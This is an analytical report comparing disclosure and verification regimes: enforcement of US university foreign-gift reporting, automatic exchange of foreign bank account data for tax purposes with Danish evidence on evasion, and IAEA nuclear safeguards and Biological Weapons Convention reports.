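To find out how much foreign money is still unreported, the department would have to compare universities' reports with records made for another purpose. Its lawyers did this with tax forms for a few of the investigated universities, and an official described "a tremendous amount of inconsistency". Those forms cover activities and investments abroad, not gifts from abroad, so some of the mismatches may not be unreported gifts. Federal Student Aid was open to making such comparisons regularly but had not developed a way to do it.

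### Two people and no monitoring plan

The Biden administration opened no new investigations. A change of president was enough to stop them, and later to end federal reporting of AI training runs. In October 2023 the department formally returned the task to Federal Student Aid, which gave it to a group of 12 people who enforced the rules on campus crime statistics. The group got no extra staff. Two of its members, including the director, did most of the work on foreign gifts, whereas the general counsel had used eight people until January 2021.

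In February 2025, the U.S. Department of Education's Office of Inspector General found that the department staff responsible for enforcing the foreign gift disclosure rules had no monitoring plan, policies or procedures, and that the general counsel's office had no written ones to hand over to them. The staff looked for violations in tips and news stories, and had opened one inquiry that way. Seven of the 19 earlier investigations were still open, including two from 2019.

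Federal Student Aid had hoped that outside auditors, who already examine colleges every year, would also check the foreign gift reports. The White House budget office refused to add this check to the audit guide. Auditors had objected to the cost and to the task itself, because they might have no complete list of a university's foreign gifts to sample from. A department lawyer said that finding every gift would take a forensic accountant at each institution.

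A cheaper remedy is to require a senior official at every institution to certify once a year that its reports are complete or that it has nothing to report. Without that, the department can't distinguish a college with no foreign donors from one that ignores the law, because neither sends anything. Investigators could start with colleges that refused to certify or said they had nothing to report. The inspectors recommended annual certification, and Federal Student Aid agreed with most of the recommendation.

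The portal also lacked simple checks. In one reporting period, universities marked 617 gifts and contracts as restricted without describing the restriction. They had ticked the wrong box in almost 98% of these cases. Several universities seem to have attributed South Korean money to North Korea because the portal listed the North under its formal name. The department published the data as universities had entered them, including the errors.

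Even so, reporting stayed above its old level. The release for the six months to January 2024 added nearly $3.8 billion in transactions. The U.S. Department of Education reported a total of $5.2 billion for all of 2025, when enforcement had resumed. Universities that had set up procedures in 2020 probably kept using them when nobody was investigating. The comparison is rough because a single Chinese contract accounted for $354 million of the earlier total and a release can include late reports.

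Between 28 February and 16 December 2025, universities reported more than $2 billion in foreign gifts and contracts after the deadline. They may have neglected the rule during the years of little enforcement, or the new administration's threats may have prompted them to recheck their records. The department could measure how much was late only because the universities eventually reported it.

### The case on each side

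By March 2026 the second Trump administration had returned enforcement to the general counsel and opened four investigations into Harvard, Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Michigan. Investigations into Duke and North Dakota followed in September, according to the National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*. The department accuses both universities of, among other things, listing government bodies as private donors.

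A new portal opened in January 2026 that lets universities upload many transactions at once and track their corrections. Under a February 2026 agreement, the State Department runs the portal and carries out investigations at the Education Department's direction. State Department staff can now routinely see the complete submissions, including the parts hidden from the public, so people with national security expertise read reports that two overstretched officials used to handle. The administration also wants to close the Education Department, and Ropes & Gray expects that the State Department might then take over the whole task.

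Universities' main complaint is that they do not know exactly what to report. They had asked the department whether gifts to a separate fund-raising foundation count, according to the law firm HMBR's *Client Alert*. They also have to judge whether a donor is acting as an agent for someone abroad. When they sign a contract, they have to estimate its lifetime value, which is hard for a technology licence that may earn nothing or millions. The information is spread across fund-raising, research, purchasing and academic offices.

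They also see the enforcement as selective and hostile. The American Council on Education wrote in 2020 that some of the investigated universities had tried to comply for years, and that others had come forward to correct their records before the department investigated them. It warned that universities had become afraid to ask questions in case they were investigated next. The council did not count how often this happened, and reports still rose, but a university that fears its regulator may well decide doubtful cases without asking the department.

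Some of the U.S. Department of Education's demands go well beyond gifts. In 2025, according to its own announcement, it asked Harvard for records on expelled foreign students and for their email usernames. Such records can hardly show whether Harvard reported its donations correctly, which makes the complaint about the department's motives easier to believe.

The government responds that the duty is old and the sums are large. Unclear definitions may excuse a university that reported the wrong figure for a complicated contract, but not one that took millions from abroad and filed nothing. By 2025 the department had also published answers to more than 30 common questions. A career lawyer at the department said in 2020 that the interest in oversight was not partisan, and in March 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to tighten the law, with votes from both parties.

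That bill, the DETERRENT Act, would lower the threshold to $50,000 and remove it for countries "of concern" such as China. Universities would need a waiver to sign contracts with those countries. The bill would also write fines into the statute, and a university that lost three civil actions would lose its access to student aid. The department's only current basis for claiming a power to fine is its 2020 reading of the student aid rules, which universities dispute, so fines set by Congress would be harder to challenge. But the lower threshold would produce many more reports, and opponents argue that the department is not equipped for its new powers. As of April 2026, the Senate committee in charge had not set a date for a vote. The department planned to start work on the first Section 117 regulations later that year.

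### The dispute over donors' names

Since 2020 the Education Department has collected the names and addresses of foreign donors, although the statute does not require this information for private donors. Universities feared that donors could be persecuted at home if their names became public, and the department assured the universities that it would not publish them.

The U.S. Department of Education changed course in 2026, announcing on 6 July that it would publish every name from past reports on 15 July. On 14 July, it limited the release to 92 foreign entities that appear on US government lists, and linked their payments to particular universities. The department's *Reminder* (2026) records that it postponed releasing the remaining names to 29 July, then to 12 August and then to 26 August. It postponed the release six times in all, the last time to 2 October.

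The Association of American Universities, which represents about 70 research universities, sued on 1 October and won a temporary order the same day. Judge Tanya Chutkan extended the protection with a preliminary injunction on 13 November, according to Townhall's *Judge Blocks Education Department From Releasing Names of Top Foreign Donors* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what a "report" is. The department argues that foreign sources' names are public because universities include them in their reports, which the statute makes public. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of Education To Publish Foreign Source Names*, it also argues that people need the names to judge foreign influence on research. Chutkan held that the statute requires only totals by country. *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders* (Quinn, 2026) explains that the case also concerns whether the department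 may break its promise of confidentiality without a sufficient reason. The ruling is preliminary, and universities must still file their reports.

The public can learn fairly little from totals alone. In May 2026 the department's website showed $72 billion in foreign money without giving the period. An official of the American Council on Education told Higher Ed Dive that this looked like one year's figure (*A new site tracks foreign gifts to colleges. Is it misleading?*). The $72 billion was the sum of all reports since 1986, about 14 times the total for 2025.

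Even if the department never publishes donors' names, it uses them to check whether several smaller gifts came from the same source and together reached $250,000. If the courts decide that it may not collect the names, it will have to trust each university to add up each donor's gifts correctly.

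## Foreign bank accounts declared by owners and reported by banks

The Education Department has no independent list of foreign gifts to compare with what universities report. Tax authorities long had the same problem with foreign bank accounts, because they depended on the owners to declare them. In the 2010s, more than 100 governments began requiring banks to report the accounts as well. In Denmark, where researchers have studied the results most closely, this revealed most of the hidden money to the tax authorities.

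Keeping money abroad is legal, but in most countries residents have to declare the interest and dividends it earns. An owner who doesn't declare this income saves tax every year and avoids questions about where the money came from.

### Exchange on request

Under the older system, a tax authority could ask a foreign counterpart for information about a taxpayer only if it already had grounds for suspicion. After the financial crisis of 2008, the G20 governments made each tax haven sign at least twelve agreements to exchange information on request. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agreements had little effect because prior suspicion was hard to establish and many pairs of countries had no agreement.

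Before the reforms, more than 90% of offshore financial wealth escaped tax authorities, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris. Audits did not help much, because a foreign account left no paper trail at home. Leniency did not help much either. Denmark offered an amnesty in 2012 and 2013, with no criminal charges and capped penalties for people who came forward, but only 192 taxpayers used it.

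Countries still request tax information from each other, but requests can cover only a small share of accounts. Developing countries sent 4,659 requests in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). That year they automatically received data on 53 million accounts. A request can uncover far more about one suspect than an automatic report does, but it doesn't help find owners whom nobody suspects.

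### What third-party reporting does at home

Governments had good reason to expect more from banks' reports than from owners' declarations, because they had used third-party reporting at home for decades. Employers report wages and domestic banks report interest, so a taxpayer who omits either contradicts a record the tax office already holds.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, measured the difference in Denmark. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The evasion rate on income reported by a third party was 0.23% overall and below 1% in every category. For self-employment income, which people mostly report themselves, Boas and colleagues put the Danish evasion rate at around 40%.

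American figures follow the same pattern. In the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the US Internal Revenue Service sorts income by how much of it others report:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report most of it, and the payer also deducts tax in advance (wages) | 1% |
| Others report most of it, but nobody deducts tax in advance | 6% |
| Others report little or none of it (such as the profits of sole traders) | 55% |

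The 6% figure is the better guide to what bank reports can achieve, because employers deduct tax as well as report pay. The IRS projects that income in the bottom row accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that Americans did not pay voluntarily and on time for 2022.

These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. It also adjusts for income that auditors fail to find, so the 55% depends partly on modelling. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 projections were still the latest official ones in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

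Neither set of figures proves that third-party reporting causes people to declare their income honestly. The Danish study randomized who was audited, but not whose income a third party reported. A plumber paid in cash differs from a salaried nurse in many ways, including how easily each could hide income if nobody else reported it. A better test would keep the kind of income the same and change only who reports it, and the new rules on foreign accounts came close to that.

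### How the data travel

The United States acted first, passing the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010. The act requires banks and other financial institutions worldwide to report on their American customers. If a foreign bank refuses, payers withhold tax from the payments it receives from the United States. Almost all of these institutions agreed to report. Many countries' secrecy laws obstructed reporting, so the United States negotiated bilateral agreements. Under most of them, a bank gives the data to its own country's tax authority, which passes them to the United States. The first data arrived in 2015, and by 2022 the United States had agreements with 113 countries.

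The G20 endorsed automatic exchange as a global standard in 2013. A year later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which specifies who has to report, about whom, and in what form. A few countries exchanged their first data in 2017. Most, including Switzerland, began in 2018.

Suppose a Danish resident keeps €1 million at a bank in Singapore. The process then runs like this:

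1. The bank establishes where the customer is resident for tax. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also has to find out which people own or control it.
2. Once a year, the bank reports the owner's identity, the balance, the interest and dividends, and the proceeds of any sales to Singapore's tax authority.
3. Singapore's authority sends the report to Denmark, along with those on all other Danish residents.
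4. The Danish authority matches the report to a taxpayer by name, address, birth date and tax number, and can compare the income with the tax return.

The owner still has to declare the income, but officials now get the information even if the owner has never heard of the rule or ignores it. They no longer need to suspect the owner first.

In 2018 authorities exchanged information on 47 million accounts holding €5 trillion. By 2024 the exchanges covered over 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion, and 116 jurisdictions took part, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020) quotes a Reuters report that described the first €5 trillion as previously hidden. Not all of it can have been hidden, because banks report honest customers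 too. The totals measure how much banks report and are weak evidence of how much evasion has stopped.

### What Danish taxpayers did

Boas and colleagues measured evasion by linking every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark, about 650,000 a year, to the income, wealth and bank transfers of the whole population. Hidden money could become taxable if its owner brought it home, started declaring it, or got caught.

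Money brought home no longer appears in foreign banks' reports, so the researchers measured it using transfers into Danish banks. They compared transfers people received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers they received from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the CRS was announced, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. Transfers from countries that are not tax havens showed no such change, and leaving out people who had used the amnesty barely changed the result.

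Danes brought home an estimated 13.2 billion kroner, roughly $2 billion, between 2013 and 2019. Their reported wealth rose by the same amount as the transfers, which suggests that the money had been hidden. More than half of the effect came from the richest 0.1%, and much of the effect came before any bank had sent a report. Like the solvent owners in the earlier example, people responded to the chance of detection they expected.

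The number of Danes who declared foreign financial income tripled from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. It jumped in 2016 among people with accounts in countries that began reporting for that year, and in 2017 among people with accounts in countries that began a year later. This timing makes another cause unlikely. However, most of the new declarations were for small sums. The number of people declaring more than 100,000 kroner of foreign income showed no clear jump, perhaps because the richest evaders had already moved their money.

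For the third route, the tax authority audited 543 people whose banks had reported more foreign income than they had declared. The sample was random except that it included nearly all of the 100 largest discrepancies. Scaled up to everyone with a gap of at least 5,000 kroner (about $800), the results imply that 78% had broken the rules.

Boas and colleagues then compared the effects with the 30.1 billion kroner that they think Danes would otherwise have kept hidden in their own names in 2019:

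| What happened to the money | Share |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and began declaring it | 20% |
| The tax authority can now see it, but most is still untaxed | 12% |
| Still neither taxed nor visible | 24% |

Automatic exchange closed an estimated 67% of the gap, usually rounded to 70%, after counting the money that the audits recovered. The total of 30.1 billion is the least certain figure because it describes a world without the reform. An older estimate from global investment statistics, projected forward to 2019, gives a similar 27.2 billion. Statistical uncertainty in the responses alone means the reduction could be anywhere between 56% and 95%.

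The figure covers only wealth that people hold in their own names. Nearly half of the offshore household wealth that banks report to Denmark belongs to holding companies. The audits of those companies were not random, and the researchers could not observe whether the companies declared more, so the evidence that compliance improved about as much for their wealth is weaker. But even if the reform achieved nothing for company-held wealth, its benefits to Denmark were still 7.7 times the costs to the tax authority and the banks.

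### From Denmark to the world

The first claims about the rest of the world were extrapolated from Denmark. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in ten years. In 2024 Boas and colleagues wrote that information exchange had closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Their 2026 revision keeps the number but defines it as a decline relative to what would have happened without the policy. This differs from the change since 2013, because offshore wealth could have grown in the meantime.

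Parrinello reports that banks in tax havens declare about 40% less wealth under the CRS than those havens are estimated to hold. This makes a threefold fall in the untaxed share of offshore wealth less likely. If 90% was untaxed before, such a fall would leave 30% untaxed. With 40% missing from the reports, that is possible only if owners pay tax on practically everything the banks report and on a quarter of what they don't. Both estimates are rough, so the threefold fall could still be true, but it now looks like the optimistic end of the range.

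The gap also varies a lot between countries. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, by Boas, Collin and colleagues, uses data from 26 countries and estimates that the CRS covers between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth in those with the most detailed figures. This variation is a reason to check whether the Danish result holds in another country before applying it there. Denmark is not the only country where compliance improved, however. According to Boas and colleagues, working papers from 2026 also find large improvements in France, South Africa and Colombia.

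### Why banks report, and when they don't

An owner whose €1 million foreign account earns 4% a year, taxed at 50%, saves €20,000 a year by not declaring the income. The bank may earn €5,000 a year in fees from the same account, so it gains less from hiding it than the owner does. The bank also risks more, because a single leak or inspection could expose thousands of accounts at once. It doesn't have to investigate to report an account, because it already records balances and payments for its own business, as a cloud provider records computing time to bill customers.

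Some banks, though, built their business on secrecy, and a bank that expects to lose most of its customers by reporting them has a strong motive not to report. FATCA dealt with this by threatening the banks' own income, but the CRS has no such threat. Denmark can't easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's authority collects no extra tax when it makes its banks report on Danes. African customs services have the same problem with departure declarations. Under the CRS, countries must send data to receive them, and an OECD forum reviews whether they enforce the rules. In a 2023 assessment, 36% of 101 jurisdictions were partly or wholly non-compliant.

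In a study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, which Parrinello summarises, owners brought up to 73% more money home when tax havens enforced the standard strongly, and did not react at all when enforcement was weak. The law was the same in both groups, so requiring banks to report seems to do little unless they face the threat of enforcement.

Boas and colleagues also estimated how many accounts foreign banks leave out. Danish banks report cross-border transfers, which gives the tax authority a second record that foreign banks do not control. This record showed 20,383 people who transferred money to or from their own account in a CRS country in both 2019 and 2020. Foreign banks should have reported all of them for 2019, but the authority could find reports for only 48%. Part of the shortfall arises because the authority can match only 68% of all the reports it receives to a person. If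 banks had reported everyone, it should have found reports for about 68% of these people. Finding 48% rather than 68% implies that banks sent no usable report, or that owners used a loophole, in about 30% of cases. These accounts were mostly smaller and held about 17% of the wealth.

People who make open transfers from a hidden account are probably not the most careful evaders, so the true share could be higher. The figure is still an estimate of missing reports, and the European Commission has no such estimate for undeclared cash.

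The duty to report an account sometimes falls on a firm that the account's owner controls. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man. The rules exempted the bank from reviewing and reporting 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. The duty fell instead on the funds, trust companies and wealth managers that held accounts there for their clients, and some clients control these firms. This was one bank, and the other firms may have reported some of the money honestly. But an investment company can easily qualify as a "financial institution" under the CRS, with its own duty to report, if an outside manager runs part of its portfolio. Parrinello proposes to close this route by making banks report every account they maintain.

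### What still escapes

The United States, the world's largest financial centre, does not take part in the CRS. Boas and colleagues see no obvious gap in the system because they count FATCA as part of it, and the United States does send some data to partner countries under its FATCA agreements. Those data include interest and dividends but not account balances, so they would reveal very little about a Danish owner of American shares that pay no dividend.

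Other owners have moved into assets that the CRS leaves out, such as property, gold and, so far, cryptocurrencies. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate, according to Parrinello. By January 2026, 76 governments had committed to exchanging data on crypto-assets, and the OECD announced in *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* that it expects the first exchanges in 2027. Only 26 had committed to exchanging data on property, and they will share whatever their own registers contain, without a standard form from a third party.

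A company can also avoid having its owners named by presenting itself as an "active" business. Banks must identify the owners of a passive company, which mostly holds investments, but not those of an active one, which earns most of its income from trade. The company tells the bank which kind it is, and the bank is supposed to check. Banks have little incentive to check closely, because accepting a false answer saves work and keeps the customer. In data from 16 countries, companies held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth in them, and about half of that wealth belonged to companies classed as active.

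Customers can misdirect a bank's report by claiming a false residence, because the bank sends the report to the country where the customer appears to live. Some countries sell citizenship, a few for as little as $100,000, and a customer who shows the bank a passport from one of them may have the report sent there instead of to their home country. Deposits in tax havens from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began, according to a study by Langenmayr and Zyska that Parrinello cites. Genuine migrants could account for some of that increase, but it is large for countries that attract people mostly by selling them citizenship.

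### Reports that tax offices cannot easily use

Danes failed to declare at least 16% of the foreign interest and dividends that banks had reported to the authorities in 2019. In the earlier experiment, the undeclared share of domestic income reported by third parties was below 1%. The foreign reports were new, and some account owners may not have known about them. But the tax office also made limited use of them. It fills in Danes' tax returns in advance with data from domestic banks and employers, but not with data from foreign banks.

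In the audits, only about 45% of the 100 people with the largest gaps between the bank's figure and their own had broken the rules. The other gaps came from income that taxpayers had entered in the wrong box or from mistakes by the banks, which had reported the wrong amount or currency, income that did not exist, and people who did not live in Denmark. About a quarter of foreign banks, almost all of them small, sent only reports that the tax authority could not match to anyone. If a Danish bank did that, the authority could make it fix the problem. If the authority had sent automatic tax bills based on such data, it would have wrongly charged many honest people, so officials have to check cases one by one, and they can't check them all.

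A letter is much cheaper than an audit. In 2018 the Danish authority wrote to some of the people it had matched to a foreign account, telling them what it knew. That June, 8% of them corrected their return for 2016, compared with less than 1% of similar people who got no letter. The authority did not choose the recipients at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference appeared in the months when the letters went out, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

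The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* includes a warning from the Danish study's researchers that developing countries may benefit less because their tax authorities have less money and staff to use the data. Many were slow to join because a country receives no bank data until it can collect and protect its own. Those that have joined do seem to benefit. Developing countries identified 70% of the €4 billion in extra revenue that governments attributed to exchanges of tax information in 2024, according to the OECD's *Global Forum’s tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. That total does not separate automatic reports from information sent on request, and it leaves out the tax that people began to pay without being asked.

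## Nuclear and biological declarations between states

A tax office can check a return against a bank's records because the taxpayer does not control the bank. A government that has to declare its own activities controls most of the sources an outsider could use to check them, including customs records, laboratory licences and the staff of its weapons plants. Two treaties that took effect in the 1970s ask for such declarations. IAEA inspectors check what states without nuclear weapons declare under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nobody checks the declarations made under the Biological Weapons Convention.

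### How nuclear safeguards work

Every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that has no nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. These agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, except material still in mines and ore mills.

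The state first reports all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. It divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure all the material that enters and leaves. For each zone, it reports changes monthly and draws up a balance after every physical stocktaking. It must also submit the design of any new plant before nuclear material enters it.

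The IAEA uses these reports to keep its own running inventory. Its inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements and samples. They can also attach seals and install cameras.

The agreement also limits what inspectors can do. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points". They usually have to give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), though they can make some visits unannounced. Routine inspection of a reactor may take no more than 50 person-days a year, and a state can reject individual inspectors. To look elsewhere, the IAEA can request a "special inspection", but it needs either the state's agreement or a decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.

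One clause partly makes up for this by letting the Board report a state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without proof that the state has diverted material to weapons. Customs officers have to find undeclared cash and the US Education Department has to find unreported gifts, but here the state has to supply enough evidence for inspectors to rule out a diversion, so obstruction counts against it.

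### What measurement error hides

Inspectors compare the stock that the books predict with the stock that the plant can show them. The difference is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF). US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock. At a reactor, the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, as they could count chips in a data centre, so MUF should be zero. Plants that handle powders and liquids have to measure them instead, and there MUF is almost never zero.

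Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and finds 290 kg at the closing stocktaking. It should have 300 kg, so 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg from which the IAEA considers a state might be able to make a bomb. But the IAEA also expects an error of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance, which here means a standard deviation of 75 kg. Even if nobody took anything, the plant would show a shortfall of 10 kg or more in about 45% of years.

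To keep false alarms down to 5%, the IAEA would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, or 123 kg. A real loss would have to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to set off the alarm 95% of the time. The smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect is therefore

E = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,500 kg ≈ 247 kg

or enough for about 30 bombs. If the state took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to 6%. Monthly stocktaking would bring E down to about 21 kg, if the error stayed at 1% of what passed through, but the operator would have to interrupt production twelve times a year. A state that spread the theft over the year would be taking less than 700 grams a month.

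The example follows a 1990 estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller's figure was 246 kg, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The IAEA later stopped using this formula as a standard. Lyman, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that this may have served to conceal poor results. However, the estimate covers only bookkeeping, and a thief would also have to get past the seals and cameras.

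Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. By 1994 a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan was missing about 69 kg of plutonium, which its operator attributed to powder stuck inside the equipment. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the powder. According to Lyman, the operator agreed only after an American campaign group made the shortfall public, and reducing it to less than 10 kg then took more than two years and $100 million.

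At Britain's Thorp plant, which was under European rather than IAEA safeguards, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The loss went unnoticed for eight months, although the inspectors' goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. The plant's accountants noticed it before anyone in charge of safety. Neither plant is known to have lost plutonium to a weapons programme, but a state that had diverted some could give the same explanations and take as long to investigate them.

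### What Iraq and North Korea left out

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings they had no right to enter. More accurate scales would not have exposed the programme, because Iraq never declared the uranium used in it.

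In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and had the dust analyzed. Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since indicates when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations in different years, and therefore to more plutonium than North Korea had declared, but they could not show how much more.

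In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. So the inspectors caught a false declaration within a year of receiving it, but nobody managed to make North Korea correct it.

After these two cases the IAEA needed new legal powers for part of its search for undeclared material. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if that research involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples there.

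The protocol also adds third-party reporting by requiring states to report their exports of specialised equipment and materials. A state that exports nuclear-grade graphite, for instance, reports sales to any one country above 30 tonnes in 12 months, and the IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm them. A government that wants to hide a reactor therefore also has to persuade its supplier countries not to report their exports, or buy from a country that has not accepted the protocol.

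The IAEA can encourage openness without fines by inspecting some plants less often. It can do this if it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in a country and draws a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Lyman objects that the agency should not neglect basic accounting in exchange, and notes that its head of safeguards had admitted the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret activity. The objection seems fair, since finding no signs is weak evidence where inspectors have hardly looked.

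### Iran since June 2025

Iran has not applied the Additional Protocol since 2021, and it now keeps inspectors away from much of what it declared under its basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed those sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

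Nobody outside Iran can say how much of its highly enriched uranium survived the bombing in June 2025 or where it is now. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on 13 June. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but with further enrichment the stock could be enough for up to ten weapons.

The IAEA does not know the location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

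In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. In a report that reached the press on 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out diversion by Iran and proposed that inspectors return in stages. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran maintains that it is meeting its obligations.

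The IAEA accepts that attacks on nuclear sites have created an unprecedented situation, and a government at war has understandable reasons to keep foreigners out of bombed buildings. Under the IAEA model agreement, a state can limit access further in unusual circumstances, but it must promptly work out with the agency how inspectors can still do their job. The war can therefore justify delaying and restricting inspections, but hardly refusing them indefinitely.

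The inspectors' inability to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran diverted it. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Even with the inspectors shut out, other governments know how much material is in doubt and since when. They have no comparable figures for any country's biological work.

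### Yearly reports on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it has no verification system. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study of the reports that members exchange, finds that the treaty therefore lacks the institutional capacity to support or enforce members' commitments.

Members agreed on these reports, the confidence-building measures, in 1986. Each state is supposed to fill in six forms by 15 April every year:

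| Form | Subject |
|---|---|
| A | High-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Policy on publishing research |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
| G | Vaccine factories |

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention deleted reporting form D in 2011 and have not changed the other forms much since 1991. The treaty's review conferences have "urged" or "called upon" states to report, but a state that doesn't report faces no penalty. Daniel Feakes, who heads the treaty's support unit, told a working group in August 2025 that the reports are not meant for judging compliance and are not declarations in the treaty's sense, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

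A record 113 states reported in 2024, about 60% of the 189 members that CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts. In 2025, states had submitted 102 reports by mid-August, 14 more than by the same point in 2024. The number of states that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

Feakes attributes much of this rise to outreach. Since 2022 the support unit has held 55 training events, and nine states reported for the first time in 2025. This suggests that many states had not reported because they lacked knowledge or staff, as with American universities and their foreign gifts. Feakes also mentions that some officials have no legal power to demand the information from other parts of their own government. But training can't persuade a government to disclose what it wants to hide, and the count of reports includes poor and false ones.

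Few people read the reports. In 2025, 65% of the reporting states restricted theirs to other governments, which left about 36 public reports from the whole membership. Governments can read all of them, but when the support unit surveyed about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, only 7% (about four people) said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% said they never did. Officials who attend a workshop on the treaty are probably more interested in it than other officials, so the true share of regular readers may be lower.

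The support unit counts the reports but does not analyse their contents. Switzerland asked for such an analysis at the August 2025 meeting. Iran wanted to know where the information would come from and opposed the use of open sources. Excluding open sources would rule out comparing a report with scientific papers, company websites or satellite images, which are almost the only independent evidence available without inspectors.

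### The Soviet returns

Russia told the same meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. The Soviet Union submitted the first reports while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its reports listed some of the laboratories involved but described their work as peaceful or defensive.

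Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which the reports had not exposed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and Russia admitted to past offensive work in its report that year. A careful reader of the earlier reports might have wondered why the laboratories were so large, but nobody had the right to inspect them.

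The false reports may still have been useful because they named sites, so Western governments could later compare Moscow's claims with what Pasechnik told them. A state that files a detailed false report takes a greater risk than one that files nothing, but only if someone eventually obtains other evidence.

### Arguments over biological inspection

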